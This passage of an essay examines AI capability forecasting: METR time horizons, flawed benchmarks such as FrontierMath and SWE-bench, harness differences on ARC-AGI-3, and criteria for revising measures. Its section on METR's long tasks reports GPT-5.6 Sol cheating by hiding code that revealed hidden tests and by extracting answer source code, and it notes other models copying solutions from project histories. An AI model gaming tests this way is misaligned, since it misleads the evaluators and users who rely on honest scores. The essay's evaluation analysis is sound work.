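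Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is also harder to see in public models alone. Zvi says their results could be read as one jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. Growth is super-exponential in the sense that matters for these forecasts only if the pace keeps rising, so a single doubling of the pace is not enough.

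### Horizons on a company's own work

Forecasts for METR's tasks may also be of little use for predicting how AI will perform in ordinary research. Naam extends his criticism of benchmark horizons to *AI 2027* and argues that the gap is widening between such forecasts and the work AI models do inside AI companies. His evidence includes OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's logistic formula can convert these success rates into rough horizons if we treat the tasks in the two groups as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

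| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon is well below the 6.5 hours that METR measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, but it doubles about every five months, much like the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon hardly changes, which is consistent with Naam's complaint. The 80% figures are less reliable, though, because they come from extending a curve drawn through two points to tasks far shorter than any in the data. Whether progress on real work is slower than the benchmark trend therefore depends on the success rate used.

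### Predicting a horizon before METR measures it

Testing a model takes METR at least a week or two, so forecasters have tried to estimate time horizons before METR does. A February 2026 forecast added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's index, then fitted a line from index score to log horizon on eight models that METR had already tested. The line fit those eight models well. For the two newest models, it predicted a much longer horizon for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.3-Codex, largely because of Opus 4.6's very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI.

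Google then published a full set of scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refitting the index with these scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of one of the coding benchmarks. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had any new scores. METR's figures, after its March correction, were 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the extra data had made the ranking worse. Each model had only three or four benchmark scores, so a change in the estimated difficulty of one benchmark could decide their order. The forecaster had distrusted the first result and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex. A poll of his followers had averaged 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

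Another forecast proved too low within months. Researchers had estimated time horizons for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning, using data up to April 2026. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The estimate is uncertain, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solves nearly all the tasks in the set. But even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

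### Where the scale runs out

METR's own suite has the same problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged version as nearly saturated. When METR tested Mythos Preview, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder, as cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval contains Cotra's whole central range for the end of 2026, 15 to 40 hours, so the suite could not show whether her forecast was too low.

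Because there are so few long tasks, the scoring of a handful of attempts can decide the result. METR (2026) had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

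Sol's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts the attempts in which the model cheated as failures, about 71 hours if it leaves them out, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Counting them as failures can be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out works only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. METR adds that the wording of the prompts may affect how often a model cheats.

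The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. That gap represents just over a year of progress on the 89-day trend and more than two and a half years on the 207-day trend. Sol would be slightly behind Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, if its time horizon were 11.3 hours, and far above every line in the first table if it were 270 hours. No choice of curve can make up for an uncertainty this large in the latest point. The two higher figures are also extrapolations far beyond the suite's longest task, which is 30 hours.

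METR has since turned to other tests, using five tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026). They included a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to judge. Newsroom America reports that a November update by Kinniment and colleagues found some capabilities still improving exponentially, but models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters would need earlier models' scores on the new tasks to connect these results to the old trend.

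## When changing the measure is justified

When a forecast of AI capability misses, someone can usually find a fault in the test. The fault is often real, because benchmarks contain wrong answer keys, bad graders and leaked questions. But if a forecaster blames the test after every miss, no result can show that the forecast was wrong.

### Two ways to save a theory

In 1821, the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard couldn't find an orbit for Uranus that fitted every recorded position. He discarded the oldest observations as inaccurate and used the rest to calculate tables of the planet's future positions, but Uranus soon drifted from those predictions. Urbain Le Verrier later supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet must be. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of his predicted position.

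Both men kept Newton's theory of gravity and changed something else to explain a failed prediction. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968, expanded 1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists normally work this way. They protect a hard core of basic ideas by adjusting a belt of lesser assumptions around it, such as the number of planets or the accuracy of old telescopes. An adjustment is progressive if it makes new predictions and at least some of them come true, and degenerating if it only absorbs the failure. Le Verrier's new planet was progressive, but Bouvard only discarded observations, which gave astronomers nothing new to look for. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

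In AI forecasting, the hard core might be the belief that capability grows exponentially. The protective belt would then include the assumption that a particular benchmark measures capability.

Forbidding any change to a benchmark would preserve its faults, even though it would also prevent excuses. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that several models correctly answered one public FrontierMath problem as printed, but the problem's author had meant to ask a different question. Keeping that problem would penalise models for correctly answering the question they were given.

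Four checks help to separate a repair from an excuse:

1. Someone can demonstrate the fault without mentioning any forecast.
2. Researchers apply the repair to old results as well as new ones.
3. They publish both the old and the new series for some of the same models.
4. They test the revised measure on data that played no part in the revision.

Testing on new data is the closest equivalent to looking for Neptune. METR's removal of an unwanted penalty from its fitting procedure easily passes the first two checks, and the programming error behind Chinchilla's faulty fit was just as easy to demonstrate. Replacing exact-match scores with partial credit is harder to defend as a repair, because exact match isn't a fault if users need the whole answer to be correct.

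### FrontierMath's wrong answers

Epoch AI once estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems had errors. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

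Errors in mathematics problems are among the clearest faults a benchmark can have, because mathematicians can check them regardless of what they expect of AI. But the search for errors in FrontierMath may have been biased. If the AI reviewers mostly flagged problems where their own answers differed from the key, they would find errors that wrongly lowered models' scores and miss those that wrongly raised them. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason to check carefully any repair that raises scores. However, scores rose for models generally and the rankings stayed much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

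Epoch rescored some notable older models and kept the old series online. Nobody has yet given the corrected set a good test on fresh problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five AI models 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the other four scored zero, so the results can't show whether the corrected set ranks models better than the old one did.

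A trend line that ignores the change of version will be much too steep. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems (31%) in Tier 4, the hardest group, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected set in June, so the two results seem to show a gain of 57 points in five months.

Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. If no model could get credit for those 19, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of about 30 sound problems, or about 50%, and the correction explains roughly 20 of the 57 points. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, when only the uncorrected version existed.

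### Two coding tests that OpenAI abandoned

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress on it slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Software engineers examined the 138 of its 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those 138. The tests for one problem import a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

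That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody can solve these problems honestly and the rest are sound, the highest honest score is about 84%, so a slowdown near 81% is unsurprising.

The fault is easy to demonstrate, but OpenAI searched only among problems that models failed, which finds tests that reject good code and mostly misses tests that accept bad code. Leaked answers also raise scores, and nobody knows whether they raise them more than the tests that reject good code lower them. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6 points of its score.

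OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of repairing it, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. The two tests' results overlapped somewhat. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that the same four models led on both, with much lower scores on Pro. Plotting both tests' scores as one continuous trend would make the best models appear to suddenly get worse.

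The record on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro as the replacement.

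The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, or 66%. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so at least 105 of its passes must be on broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

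OpenAI can't have been trying to explain away a disappointing result, because scores on SWE-Bench Pro were climbing fast. But it published no corrected task set or rescored results with its audit, so a forecaster can't tell how much of the 57-point rise is real. The missing scores may be recoverable. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tracks models back to GPT-4o, and anyone with those models' task-by-task results and a list of the sound tasks could recalculate the trend. Until someone does, it is safer to end the series than to add new scores to it.

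### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 gives models unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions they need with the number people need. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each screen and determines what it remembers. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, at first used one minimal harness for every model on its official leaderboard. According to The Decoder, it did so because Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game known in advance and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

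In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Five days later, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness had been deleting Sol's private reasoning after every move, and dropping the oldest moves once the history grew long. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

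François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, agreed that general-purpose settings were fair if any customer could use them, but said harnesses built for the test were not. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he also acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on unpublished games.

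| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

It is easy to show that reasoning was deleted, but whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. The standard harness measures how models compare under identical minimal conditions, while the other harness measures what a model can do with its developer's memory tools. ARC Prize has therefore added a second measure and left the first unchanged, and it promises in its testing policy to report the two separately.

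The settings passed a fair test on new data. OpenAI had tried them on public games with an older model, and they then helped a newer model on unpublished games. The treatment of old results is weaker, because in late November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* page listed 7.78% for GPT-5.6, 30.16% for Opus 5 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single column without harness labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including TNW itself.

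The score rose 70 points from Opus 5's 30.2% to Astra's 99.9%, but 37 of those points come from the change of harness. Treating the whole rise as a gain in capability is a larger error on a log-odds scale like the one behind Epoch's index, which spreads out scores near 100%. On that scale, the change of harness accounts for about 82% of the rise. A forecaster should draw a separate line for each harness, and the line for the new one begins with Astra unless someone reruns the older models on it.

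### The same freedom with curves

Forecasters can also protect a prediction without changing the test. If progress is faster than a straight-line forecast, they can add a bend at the date when the forecast failed, start the line later, or say that the forecast was about something else.

Adding a bend to a trend line always improves its fit to past data, but Krajewski and colleagues found that four extra parameters made the forecasts worse. Moving the start of METR's trend from 2019 to 2024 more than halves its doubling time. Lakatos would ask what else the revision predicts. For example, if reasoning models alone caused the 2024 speed-up, other models should have kept improving at their old pace, but they didn't.

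Changes to a target are hardest to check when the target is as vague as artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize handled this well. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it was not moving the target when it later declined to call Astra a general intelligence. It had also expected models to keep needing more actions than people. When Astra, with OpenAI's memory settings, needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, ARC Prize reported that this expectation had been wrong.

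### Registration, scoring and penalties

A registered forecast is one that the forecaster records before the result exists. OpenAI registered a forecast of GPT-4's coding results, so it couldn't adjust the curve afterwards. The record should also name the version of the test. For example, the forecast "A model will pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" came true with Astra on one harness, but on the other Astra fell 27 points short.

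Test-makers can register the measure as well. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their 68 problems in advance, with a budget of $300 for each. They report every result, so failures count as much as successes. Published scores also need a record of changes. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post for Astra, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

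A registered forecast still needs a scoring rule to measure how good it was. The Brier score, where lower is better, can grade a forecaster's probabilities as well as a model's. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 gives about a 20% chance of a time horizon under 15 hours, 60% for 15 to 40 hours and 20% for more than 40. A rival who trusts the 89-day trend might give the same ranges 2%, 8% and 90%.

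| Actual horizon | Cotra's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 hours | 1.04 | 1.78 |
| 15 to 40 hours | 0.24 | 1.66 |
| Over 40 hours | 1.04 | 0.02 |

The rival scores much better in one case and much worse in the other two. Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe. But forecasts can't be scored without a result, and METR may not be able to measure such long horizons well enough to determine which row applies.

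Complexity penalties deal with added bends. Two common ones are

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L \qquad \text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

where *k* is the number of fitted constants, *n* is the number of data points and L is the probability that the fitted curve gives to the data. The curve with the lower total wins. Epoch's test for a speed-up had 17 record-setting models, and a second line adds two constants, the new slope and the date of the break. To break even, two lines must make the data 7.4 times as probable as one line does under AIC, and 17 times under BIC. Epoch applied penalties of this kind, and two lines still won.

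These penalties count only the constants in the formula, so they don't penalize a change of start date. METR's lines starting in 2019 and 2024 each have two constants, and their totals can't be compared because the lines are fitted to different sets of models. Their forecasts for early 2027 are far apart, so later results can show which line is more accurate.
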